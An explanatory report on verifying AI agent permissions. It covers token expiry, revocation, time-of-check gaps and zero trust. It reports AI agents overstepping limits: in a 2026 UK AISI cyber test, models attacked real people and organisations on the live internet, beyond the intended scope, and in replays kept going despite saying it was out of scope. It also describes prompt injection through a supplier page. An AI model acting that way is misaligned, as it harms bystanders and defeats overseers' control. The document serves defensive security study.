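# Continuous verification of AI agent permissions, and who oversees the overseers

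## What it means to authorize an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment service. It acts for a principal, the person or organization its authority comes from. An agent's authority is what it is currently allowed to do, which is often much less than what it is technically able to do. Authorizing an agent means setting that authority and enforcing it.

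In one-time setup, a principal authorizes an agent before it starts work and relies on that authorization until someone changes it. Continuous verification means checking, while the agent operates, whether its authority is still justified. The choice between them matters more for agents than for ordinary programs, whose sequence of operations a programmer fixes in advance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that the user typically gives an agent a goal and the agent picks the operations as it works. Two routes to the same goal may touch different data and services, and permission for one route need not cover the other.

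A company might authorize an agent to buy office equipment and nothing else, spend no more than $5,000 in total, and order only from a list of approved suppliers. These limits are easy to write down but harder to enforce on a system that chooses its own next step.

### The agent loop

Agents built on language models run in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A program combines the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

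The model only produces text. The surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the model's requests, so a request can always be checked before it is executed. Codex puts a description of its permissions into the prompt, including which folders the model may write to and when it should ask the user. This description only informs the model, while a sandbox, a confined environment for running commands, enforces the limits. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only its own command-line tool, so tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

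In this loop, the purchasing agent reads a request for monitors, searches a catalogue, reads the prices, and perhaps searches another catalogue. Placing the order is one of dozens of tool calls.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines what that party may do. An agent usually authenticates with a credential, a key or token that a system accepts as proof that its holder may have access. Many credentials are weak proof. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that a static API key (a long-lived password that one program presents to another) does not prove identity. Any person or program that obtains the key can use it.

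Zhou and Zhang define terms that help with the second question. A permission is one specific allowed operation. A grant gives the agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit yes to a sensitive operation or a wider grant. In the purchasing case, the $5,000 arrangement is the grant, "may place orders with this supplier" is a permission, and a manager who agrees to a $5,400 order gives an approval. The company's payment tool might accept an order for $50,000, but the tool's availability doesn't give the agent authority to place that order.

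A credential often carries a scope, which states the resources and operations it covers. Scopes nest. In an example from *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a document sits inside a folder, the folder inside a workspace, and the workspace inside an organization. A scope set one level too high therefore opens everything beneath that level. The standard remedy is the principle of least privilege, which is to give each agent only the access its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a calendar bot that violates this principle because it can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

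Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because nobody knows at the start exactly what the agent will need. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST paper, lists this among its open questions. Zhou and Zhang add that the minimum depends on the plan. Suppose an agent must write a report and can either process approved records locally or send a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan but not for the task. An administrator who trims permissions to fit the plan will miss this, because the excess comes from the choice of plan.

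Agents also delegate work, sometimes to sub-agents they create. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) sets a standard for accountable delegation, under which a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which human user the agent acts for, and that the agent has permission for the specific actions it attempts. *Overlaying Governance* extends the idea to longer chains, treating an agent as authorized only if a chain of delegation connects it to the resource and begins with a user who is allowed to access that resource.

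Existing standards fit such chains badly. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for issuing access tokens, assumes that a person is present to consent and that there is only one step of delegation, according to *AI Identity* (2026). If it is applied to agents without modification, an agent must either reuse the user's own token, in effect impersonating the user, or carry a static key with broad permissions, and in both cases nobody can later tell who did what.

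### Decision points and enforcement points

The component that decides whether to allow a request is the decision point, and the component that acts on that decision is the enforcement point. Both terms are important in zero trust, an approach to security in which no request is trusted merely because of where it comes from or an earlier login. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by instructing the enforcement point to open or close the connection.

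Rose and colleagues compare the arrangement to an airport, where passengers go through a security checkpoint and are then all trusted equally in the gate area. The checkpoint can't control what happens after that. They conclude that it should be as close as possible to what it protects, so that the area where trust goes unchecked stays small. For the purchasing agent, this suggests a check at the ordering system rather than at the edge of the company network.

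An enforcement point can also apply only the limits it receives. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that contains only the permission "may send mail". The mail service validates the credential and would deliver the summary to Bob too. The restriction is lost between the policy and the credential, even though every component works correctly by its own rules.

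### One-time setup in practice

The crudest form of one-time setup is an API key in a configuration file. NIST observes that long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get an agent working, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A consent screen is more orderly: the user clicks once to let an application read a calendar, and the application keeps reading it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* argues that delegating to an agent need not differ much from this, though the agent's autonomy calls for more care.

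Companies may instead give the agent a service account, which belongs to a program and has whatever standing permissions an administrator assigns. This at least separates the agent from its user. NIST warns against the common shortcut of running an agent under an employee's local account, where it acts with the employee's full access and the organization can no longer be sure which of them took a given action.

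Finally, a manager or committee may review the agent and approve it before deployment. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical case similar to the purchasing agent. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions "only at initial deployment". An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under a trusted identity.

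Each of these arrangements can be reasonable. For example, a key that grants limited access for a one-hour job may not need to be checked again. Problems arise when a permission goes stale, meaning that systems still accept it although the conditions that justified it no longer hold.

### When to check, and what to check

Checks can come at five moments, from the earliest to the last possible one.

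| Moment | What happens | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| At deployment | Someone reviews the agent and sets its permissions | Finance approves the $5,000 limit and the supplier list |
| At login | A system verifies the credential and opens a session | The ordering system accepts the agent's token |
| At each action | The decision point rules on every request | It compares each order with the remaining budget |
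| During an action | Monitoring continues and can cut the action short | A batch of orders halts when a supplier leaves the approved list |
| Just before the effect becomes permanent | A last check precedes the step that nobody can undo | Payment goes out only if price, supplier and authority still match |

The Australian Signals Directorate emphasizes the third row. If a system evaluates permissions at startup and not at each invocation, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision, so the guidance recommends a central decision point that verifies identity and authorization for every request. Rose and colleagues also want trust reassessed during a transaction. A policy might require fresh authorization after a certain time, when the requester turns to a new resource, or when its activity looks abnormal. Their version of zero trust is less absolute than the name suggests, because they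 accept that the evaluation behind a transaction may have happened "sometime recently", and they ask for a balance between security, availability, usability and cost.

The reason for the last row is that some actions cannot be undone. Zhou and Zhang note that withdrawing an agent's credential does not cancel a request that a service has already accepted. The joint guidance therefore recommends that a human approve actions where an error would be serious, such as deleting critical records, and that system designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions those are.

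A checker can check an agent's identity by verifying its credential, and its permission by comparing the request with the grant. It can check the agent's state: which software version is running, whether it has known vulnerabilities, and whether anyone has modified the code. It can also check behaviour by comparing what the agent does with its usual pattern or its approved objectives. A request can pass some of these checks and fail others. The purchasing agent might present a valid token and stay well within budget while running a version that nobody reviewed. Or it might order forty keyboards at three in the morning for an office of twelve. A review at deployment could catch the unreviewed version if it was already installed, but it could hardly catch the keyboard order, because the agent would not yet have done any real work to judge.

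### One order from request to payment

Suppose the purchasing agent has already spent $3,200 and the office manager asks it for six monitors. The agent reads the approved supplier list, compares catalogues and chooses a monitor at $280, or $1,680 for six. The agent's model then writes a tool call that names the supplier, item, quantity and delivery address. The harness sends the call to the enforcement point, a gateway in front of the ordering system.

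The gateway holds the order and passes the details to the decision point. The token is genuine and belongs to this agent. The supplier is on the list, monitors count as equipment, and $3,200 plus $1,680 comes to $4,880, which is under the limit. The agent runs the approved version of its software, and the order resembles earlier ones. The decision point therefore allows the order.

It should also reserve the $1,680 at the same moment. Suppose the agent had split the work between two sub-agents, one for monitors and one for chairs, and let each spend the remaining $1,800. Together they could spend $3,600 without either exceeding its own limit. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with two purchasing agents and permission to buy a single item. They propose checking the remaining allowance and reserving part of it in one indivisible step, so that two agents cannot both claim the same money.

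The gateway now releases the order. If the connection times out, the agent does not know whether the purchase went through, and trying again could buy twelve monitors. Zhou and Zhang recommend using the same identifier for every attempt at an order, so that a supplier that supports the feature can recognize a duplicate. The money stays reserved until the supplier confirms what happened.

When an agent makes a payment, the merchant may doubt that it is authorized to buy. Today's payment systems are built on the assumption that a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website, according to the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Under AP2, the agent obtains two signed documents, a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate. The Checkout Mandate gives the merchant cryptographic proof that the agent has authority to make the purchase. The price and supplier are compared with the current grant one last time,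 and the payment goes out, leaving $120. The confirmation returns to the agent's prompt, and the agent reports to the office manager.

Throughout this order, the company relies on the decision point to decide whether the agent may spend the money. But people built and configured the decision point too, and they can make mistakes, so the company needs some reason to trust its decisions. If the company relies on another overseer for that assurance, meaning any person, program, model or institution that checks an agent or another overseer, it needs a reason to trust that overseer as well.

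## Why a permission granted once can stop being justified

When the purchasing agent ordered six monitors, the decision point compared the order with the company's $5,000 grant and found that it fit. But the company may change its mind about the grant while the agent is working, and this comparison wouldn't detect that.

Suppose that in the next quarter, with a new $5,000 budget, the agent asks at 9 a.m. to buy desks for $3,000. The decision point approves the order, and the agent waits for the supplier to confirm that the desks are in stock. At noon the finance department cuts the agent's limit to $1,000. At 3 p.m. the supplier confirms, and the agent completes the purchase using the morning's approval. Its token is valid, the supplier is still on the list, and there has been no attack, but the agent has spent $3,000 when its limit is now $1,000.

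OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls this failure Workflow Authorization Drift and classifies it under abuse of identity and privilege by agents. *OWASP ASI03*, a glossary entry on that category from the security vendor PointGuard AI, describes the pattern as authorization that passes a check at the start of a workflow and drifts before the workflow ends.

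A second check at three o'clock would have compared the $3,000 order with the new $1,000 limit and stopped it. It is less clear that the order should have been stopped. Finance may have meant the limit to apply only to new purchases, or the supplier may charge a cancellation fee that makes stopping more expensive than going ahead. The check can detect the conflict between the old approval and the new limit, but someone must decide beforehand which takes precedence.

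### What can change after the grant

The agent can change while keeping its name and token. Its provider may replace the model, or an administrator may edit its standing instructions. Someone may connect a new tool, so that an old permission reaches further than it did on the day of the review. Changes in memory are less visible. PointGuard AI lists agents that store credentials or session data which later sessions misuse, and *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*, by the login software company Auth0, also places credentials kept across sessions in OWASP's category. The agent can also lose information on long tasks, when the harness often replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, a step called compaction. If the user mentioned in passing that the desks must not cost more than $400 each, and the summary omits this, the agent carries on without that limit.

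The agent's surroundings also change. A supplier leaves the approved list, a price goes up, or a colleague edits the spreadsheet the agent took its quantities from. Each of these events can remove a fact that made the order acceptable, even though the agent and its permission stay the same.

A permission can also stop being justified because the principal's wishes change, for example when they want a job to end. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes such a case in *AI Security When Authorization Outlives Intent*. An agent's task ended on day 10 and the employee behind it left on day 30, but the agent's token was valid for 90 days. The association also cites an OWASP figure that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are last needed. The same thing happens within a single job. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*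 (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, uses the term "lingering authority" for a permission that an agent received for one subtask and still holds after that subtask ends.

Finally, the agent encounters instructions that its principal did not write. The harness puts web pages and documents into the same prompt as the user's request, and the model may treat a sentence in a catalogue as an instruction. When someone plants the sentence for that purpose, it is called prompt injection. For example, a supplier might add text to its page instructing purchasing assistants to include a five-year warranty with every desk. Even if the agent adds it, the purchase is within the permission, because the supplier is approved and the warranty fits the budget. But the company gave the permission assuming that the agent would use it to carry out the company's requests, and that assumption no longer holds.

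A permission can stop being justified even when there is no attacker. Rashidi reports a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting, and finds that none of the access-control papers in the survey deals with this. Those papers cover whether an agent is permitted to take an action, and an unrequested action can still be permitted.

Some of these changes are much easier to detect than others. The new spending limit is a number in the finance system, so a checker only has to read it again. It can also look up the model version and the supplier list, provided someone keeps those records current. The planted sentence about warranties doesn't change the agent's identity, grant or remaining budget. To catch it, a checker would have to judge whether the purchase makes sense given what the office manager asked for, which is much harder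 than comparing two numbers.

### The gap between check and use

Security engineers call the period between checking a condition and acting on it a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. The condition may become false during that period, but the system still acts as if it were true. In the classic operating system example, a program checks a file and then opens it, but an attacker swaps the file in between. The standard remedies are to lock the file or to combine the check and the use into one indivisible operation.

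The risk grows with the length of the gap. If changes to the agent's limit arrive at random, on average λ times a day, and the gap lasts w days, the chance that at least one change falls into the gap is 1 − e^(−λw). With one change a month, that chance is less than one in a million for a gap of two seconds, about 0.8% for the six hours between the approval of the desks and their purchase, and about 79% for 47 days, the average in the OWASP figure. A gap of days is therefore a problem even if everyone is honest. A gap of seconds is mostly a problem when there is an attacker, to whom the formula does not apply because they can wait for the check and make the change immediately afterwards.

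Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made the first study of such gaps in agents built on language models. They started from AgentDojo, an existing set of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. They removed the tasks about prompt injection and those that need only one tool call, because a gap requires at least two. For each of the remaining 66, they examined the correct sequence of tool calls by hand, looking for an early call that reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call that relies on it being unchanged. They found this pattern in 56 tasks.

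They then tried three countermeasures, with GPT-4o as the main model. The first, prompt rewriting, rephrases the user's request before the agent sees it, to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools.

The second, State Integrity Monitoring, watches the sequence of tool calls. Beforehand, GPT-4o uses the tools' descriptions to label each ordered pair that could form a risky check and use. When the agent is about to complete such a pair, the monitor halts the call and alerts the user. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences among AgentDojo's solutions, but only 14% among the plans the agent produced. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of vulnerable from safe sequences, it scored 0.62 on the solutions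 and 0.57 on the agent's plans. The monitor had information about what each tool does, but not about what the user had asked for.

The third countermeasure, the Tool Fuser, merges a risky pair of tools into one, so the second call follows the first without waiting for the model to respond in between. In the Slack tasks, this reduced the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories (complete records of an agent's steps on a task) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. The shorter gap is the more solid result. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the number of vulnerable trajectories fell from about eight to about five, which chance alone could easily produce. Lilienthal and Hong also counted opportunities for an attack rather than successful attacks.

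Fusing two calls into one tool removes the pause in which the model reads the first result and decides whether to go on. That is fine for looking up a channel and posting to it, but less so for reading a contract and signing it. Fusing also can't help with the desks, where the gap is a six-hour wait for a supplier.

The small gain suggests that general-purpose defences wrapped around an agent have too little information about which facts a particular action depends on. The ordering system has that information for purchases, which depend on the current limit, and it could refuse any order above that limit at the moment of payment, however the agent arrived at it. The experiment did not test this inference, but it fits with Zhou and Zhang's one-step check and reservation.

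Agents that operate a web browser have the same problem, because a page may change between the moment the agent reads it and the moment it clicks. Only two of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey have this time-of-check gap as their main subject. According to the survey, research on browser agents and on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, describes the same race between a check and an action without a shared vocabulary. ceLLMate, one of the browser systems the survey covers, restricts the network requests that the browser sends rather than what happens on the screen, because any lasting change has to reach the website through such a request. This moves the check closer to the effect, an approach the ordering-system example also supports.

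Ordinary software flaws can also open the gap. Rashidi describes one in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which is designed to ask users whether they trust a project before running anything from it. In versions before 1.0.111, code from an untrusted project could run before the user had answered.

### The UK cyber tests of July 2026

The grants discussed so far were justified when the principal made them. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, the grant was too broad from the start and had also become outdated without anyone noticing.

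AISI's *Incident Report* covers a single cybersecurity challenge, which the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but writes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

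The agents had permission to use the internet. AISI had opened the connection so that they could download tools and work in conditions similar to those of a human attacker, and it had switched off the developers' misuse filters for the same reason. But according to OpenAI's own account (2026), AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks. The task prompt identified the networks in scope and listed several systems that were out of scope, but it included no rules for using the open internet.

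None of the agents broke out of its sandbox, because none needed to. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, an opinion piece by a designer of authorization systems, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure, in which an agent goes beyond its task using abilities it already has. In a containment failure, the agent defeats the controls around it. Stronger containment would not have prevented the authority failures here, because the access the agents used was part of the design.

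AISI's explanation also includes an outdated permission. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. This is only a partial explanation, since agents went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

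### Would re-checking or a narrower grant have helped?

Checking every connection against the existing grant would have changed nothing. The grant allowed the agents to use the internet, so thousands of checks would all have passed. Re-checking can only be as good as the written permission it checks against, and the evaluators had not written down the important part.

Reviewing the permission each time a new model entered the tests would at least have made reviewers ask whether it was still justified. They might have reached the wrong answer, because AISI says it did not anticipate this use of the connection. The case for monitoring during the runs is stronger. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then contained the incident within about an hour. AISI believes that monitoring designed for the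 evaluation itself could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner.

Granting narrower access looks like the most reliable remedy. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. With these controls, an agent that tries to reach an outside system fails, whatever it has concluded about its task. The controls would have needed careful design, because a website that offers downloads may also accept messages and uploads, and a simple list of permitted sites would allow all of these. They also make evaluations somewhat less realistic, which is why AISI had left the connection open.

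The institute's follow-up study suggests that being clearer with the agent would have helped, but not enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run in a simulation. They stopped the record just before a key step, summarised it in the usual way, and edited the summary to include evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked directly, that continuing would cause harm and was out of scope. Yet when they let it resume the task, it continued in every sample, even with 16 edits. Only an explicit prohibition made a large difference, and the model still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

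Järviniemi and colleagues note that such prohibitions normally appear in the user's or operator's instructions rather than in a summary, so the figure of 3 in 25 may not apply to ordinary use. The study is still evidence against one easy form of re-checking, sending the agent updated facts and relying on it to draw the conclusion. In these replays, the model could state the right conclusion and still act against it. In its introduction to the study, AISI (2026) insists that the test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

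Narrow grants also fail if nobody checks that their limits are in force. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. OpenAI reports a similar case with the testing company Irregular, in which the made-up name of a practice target happened to match a real web address and the model attacked the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access had become available unintentionally.

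On paper, the scope in those tests was as tight as possible, but one attempt to open an outside web page from inside the test environment would have shown that the limit did not exist in practice. Finding the damage afterwards took much more work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

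AISI used both remedies. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and changed how it designs the tests. AISI then resumed most of its work.

### The case for one-time setup

The July tests discredit one-time setup only when it means a broad grant that nobody reviewed. In the best version of one-time setup, someone works out exactly what a job requires, writes a short list of permitted operations, and has an enforcement point check every request against the list. The list then stays the same until the job is done.

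Suppose the company gives its agent a prepaid card with $200 on it that works at a single supplier. The card takes a few minutes to arrange, and no service has to stay online to approve each purchase. The company knows before the agent starts that it can lose at most $200, and nothing the agent reads on a web page can raise the card's balance. An auditor can later read in one line what the agent was allowed to do, without reconstructing what information a decision service had at the time of each purchase.

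Continuous verification adds a component that makes decisions using fresh evidence, such as the agent's recent behaviour or its stated reason for a request. Anyone who can influence that evidence may be able to influence the decision. If the component is itself a language model, a planted sentence that misled the agent might mislead it too. A fixed limit depends only on the request, so an attacker has much less to manipulate.

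Some evidence supports strict fixed rules. Rashidi describes the Open Agent Passport, a system that applies a set policy to each tool call before it runs. Its developers report that a strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero, assuming nobody compromises the enforcement system itself. Another study in the survey used a pipeline called ShellSieve to test 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from the code-sharing site GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A list of forbidden commands allows every command it doesn't name, and there are many ways to delete a file. ShellSieve's result is therefore a reason to write fixed scopes that, like the prepaid card, name the one thing the agent may do.

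NIST's post of August 2026 is the most authoritative criticism of the way organizations set up agents today. It draws on public comments and discussions with companies in the field, and reports no measurements. Much of its criticism concerns static credentials and broad access, including long-lived keys, users who hand their own passwords to an agent, and roles that accumulate permissions over the years. Most of this doesn't apply to the prepaid card. A permission granted once can still be short-lived and narrow, and NIST says the tools for this, such as tightly scoped tokens that only one service will accept, are available today. It also recommends short-lived credentials for short-lived agents, and setting an expiry date at the start is still one-time setup.

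Two of NIST's points do apply to tightly scoped permissions. The first is that nobody can list in advance everything an agent will need. If the list is too short, the agent keeps failing, and the quickest fix is to widen it. According to the survey, the paper on YoloFS, a proposed file system for agents, reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent free access to their files and approving its actions constantly. A tight scope stops protecting users once they abandon it.

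NIST also warns that an agent under strict limits may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential and gain access nobody gave it. This is as much a weakness of re-checking the agent's own grant as it is of fixed scopes. An agent using someone else's credential no longer makes requests under its own name, so the decision point that guards its $5,000 will not receive them. The remedies are to remove forgotten credentials and monitor what the agent does.

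The same post also contains an argument against frequent re-checking by a person. When agents ask for approval too often, people learn to click "allow" without reading, so each additional question may be less useful than the one before.

One-time setup works worst when an initial check takes the place of limits on what a permission covers or how long it lasts. Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Authorization the Operating System for AI Security* argues that a breach involving the software product Drift persisted because authorization was checked when the token was issued "and never again." A later check might have ended the breach, but so might a token that covered less or expired sooner, and the paper does not distinguish between these remedies.

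### When each approach is the better choice

A fixed grant is the better choice when the job is short compared with the time in which its conditions usually change, someone can say beforehand which operations it needs, and the principal can bear the worst outcome the grant allows. For a one-hour job with a $200 card, a second check prevents very little and adds expense and another component that can fail. But the grant must be enforced outside the agent, and someone must have checked that the enforcement works, as the supposedly offline tests showed.

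Re-checking a permission becomes worthwhile as the work gets longer, especially when other people can change the conditions without telling the agent. It is also worthwhile just before a large or irreversible step, even in a short job, because a single check takes little effort when a $3,000 payment is at stake. Agents that read material from strangers need checks on their behaviour, since their formal authority will appear to be in order. When a provider replaces the model or someone adds a tool, the principal should review the grant itself, because a checker that correctly applies an outdated grant will approve actions the principal no longer wants.

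All of this requires a source of current information that the agent cannot alter. If finance announces the new $1,000 limit in an email and nobody enters it in the ordering system, a check at three o'clock will still use the old $5,000 limit and approve the desk order.

The two approaches can be combined. The company could cap the agent's total spending at $5,000, let orders under $100 go through with no check beyond that cap, and have the ordering system reread the current limit before any larger payment. An attacker who fooled the second check could then cost the company no more than what remained of the $5,000. The desk order would have stopped at three o'clock, and someone in finance would have had to decide whether the new limit applied.

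## Expiring, revoking and re-checking access while it is in use

The desk order went through because nothing prompted the ordering system to recheck the agent's limit between noon and three o'clock. A company can prompt a recheck in several ways. It can issue permissions that expire quickly, so the agent must keep requesting new ones. It can have the finance system send a signal whenever a limit changes. Or it can have the ordering system request a new decision for every order. Many companies combine these methods because each leaves a different gap.

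### Credentials that expire quickly

The agent proves its identity to an authorization server, the program that issues tokens, and names the access it wants. The server looks up the current rules and returns a signed token that lists the permitted operations and an expiry time. The agent attaches this token to every request. The ordering system checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the server. Once the token expires, the agent must request another.

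Checking a token locally takes little work. IDPro, a professional association for people who manage digital identities, explains that tokens let programs communicate securely without revalidating every request. But until the token expires, the ordering system will accept it whatever finance has done in the meantime. IDPro considers real-time revocation more secure and recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens to organizations that aren't ready for it.

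Expiry only helps if the system rechecks the agent's permissions at renewal. Many systems pair a short-lived access token with a long-lived refresh token, which the agent exchanges for new access tokens. If the server confirms that the refresh token is genuine but never rereads the agent's spending limit, for example, a five-minute token renewed all day is as stale as one that lasts all day.

Short token lifetimes also make agents depend more on the server that issues them. If the server goes down, agents with hour-long tokens can keep working for half an hour on average, while agents with five-minute tokens all stop within five minutes. Differences between clocks also matter more, because a service that tolerates two minutes of disagreement extends an hour-long token by 3% but a five-minute token by 40%.

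If an agent finishes its job and stops renewing its access, or a thief copies an access token, expiry ends the access without anyone having to notice.

### Signals that revoke access

Revocation signals are messages sent when something changes, so a day without changes produces almost none. If finance lowers the limit at noon, its system sends a signed notice to every service that accepts the agent's tokens. The ordering system then ends the agent's session or requires the agent to get a new token with the lower limit.

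This works only for events that someone anticipated and connected to the system that sends notices. An email from finance, for example, triggers no notice. Notices also get lost, and when none arrives, the limit may be unchanged or a notice may have gone missing, so the ordering system and the sender need to exchange test messages at intervals. The notices need signatures too, because anyone able to forge one could shut down every agent in the company.

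Signed tokens can also be harder to revoke. AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, guidance for research infrastructures, notes that OAuth's standard way to revoke a token may not apply to signed tokens, because services can verify them offline. If the ordering system does this, it won't detect that the authorization server has marked a token as revoked. The company can make the ordering system ask the server about each token, which takes more work than checking locally, or send it a list of revoked tokens and have it keep each one on the list until that token would have expired.

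Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes what companies and associations told NIST about agent security. It lists "machine-speed revocation" among the requests and names Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the filers. Some of these companies sell identity and security services, so their filings are better evidence of where products are heading than of what works.

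### A fresh decision for every request

As it did for the six monitors, the gateway in front of the ordering system sends the details of each request to the decision point, which answers yes or no based on the current rules.

This closes most of the gap, but every action now depends on the decision point being available. If it stops responding, the gateway can either refuse everything, which halts the business, or allow everything, which removes the protection, possibly at a moment an attacker chose. In NIST's account of zero trust, Rose and colleagues count disruption of the decision point among the main threats to such systems and suggest running copies in several places.

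Engineers often reduce the load by caching, which means storing a decision and reusing it for a while. A gateway that reuses each "yes" for ten minutes has in effect issued a ten-minute token. Delays also add up. Suppose the decision point works from a copy of the finance records that it refreshes every ten minutes. After a change, the copy stays out of date for five minutes on average, and the gateway's stored answer lasts another five. A system that checks every request can therefore run ten minutes behind, because it is making fresh decisions from old facts. (A decision based on current facts can still be wrong, which is a separate problem.)

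Systems can reduce overhead by checking access only for the most important actions. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable claims, such as a signature of its current code and model, and validating the identity and claims whenever the agent performs a critical operation. This would detect a replaced model as well as an expired token.

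### How many stale actions get through

Suppose a permission stops being justified at a random moment in a token's life, and the server will refuse to renew the token. If the token lasts T minutes, it has T/2 minutes left on average, so an agent that takes r actions a minute will take an average of rT/2 actions on the stale permission, and rT at worst. At six actions a minute, a 60-minute token allows an average of 180 such actions and a five-minute token allows 15.

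If the system also sends a revocation signal that takes L minutes to arrive, where L is shorter than T, the agent stops when the signal arrives or the token expires, whichever comes first. The average number of stale actions is then r(L − L²/2T). The subtracted term accounts for tokens that expire before the signal arrives. When L is much smaller than T, the result is close to rL, and the token's lifetime hardly matters. With a delay of ten seconds, the agent takes about one stale action under either token.

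| Arrangement | Average stale actions after a change | Checks in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 180 | 8 |
| 5-minute token | 15 | 96 |
| 60-minute token, signal after 10 seconds | about 1 | 8, plus one signal per change |
| Decision for every action, from current data | close to 0 | 2,880 |

A short token lifetime is a useful backup even where signals usually work. If one signal in a hundred never arrives, the average with a 60-minute token rises from about 1 to 2.8, and lost signals account for nearly two thirds of the new average. With a five-minute token, the average rises only to 1.1.

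Companies do not always use short-lived tokens to guard against a missed revocation signal. Microsoft's documentation for its cloud login service describes tokens that last up to 28 hours for programs that respond to revocation signals, which can take up to 15 minutes to take effect. An agent taking six actions a minute would take about 90 actions after its access was revoked if the signal took the full 15 minutes, and 5,040 on average if the signal never came. The tokens last this long so that people can keep working through an outage of the login service.

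The 2,880 checks in the last row are a small burden for one agent, adding about a minute to the day at 20 milliseconds each. For 10,000 agents, the decision point has to answer 1,000 requests a second without fail.

A principal can also calculate the lifetime T that minimizes the combined cost of renewals and stale actions. If each renewal costs c, each stale action does harm worth h, and changes arrive λ times a minute, the cost per minute is c/T for renewals plus λhrT/2 for stale actions. The total is lowest when T = √(2c/λhr). With one change a month, renewals at a tenth of a cent and $1 of harm per stale action, the best lifetime is just under four minutes. If a stale action does one cent of harm, it is about 38 minutes. Because of the square root, a hundredfold difference in harm changes the lifetime only tenfold.

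The weak point in this calculation is h, because an agent's actions differ so much in what they cost the company. A single stale desk order costs $3,000, while a hundred stale catalogue searches cost nothing. A token lifetime based on the average would be too short for searches and too long for payments. It makes more sense to give the agent an hour-long token for reading catalogues and require a fresh decision for each payment.

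### Usage control and zero trust

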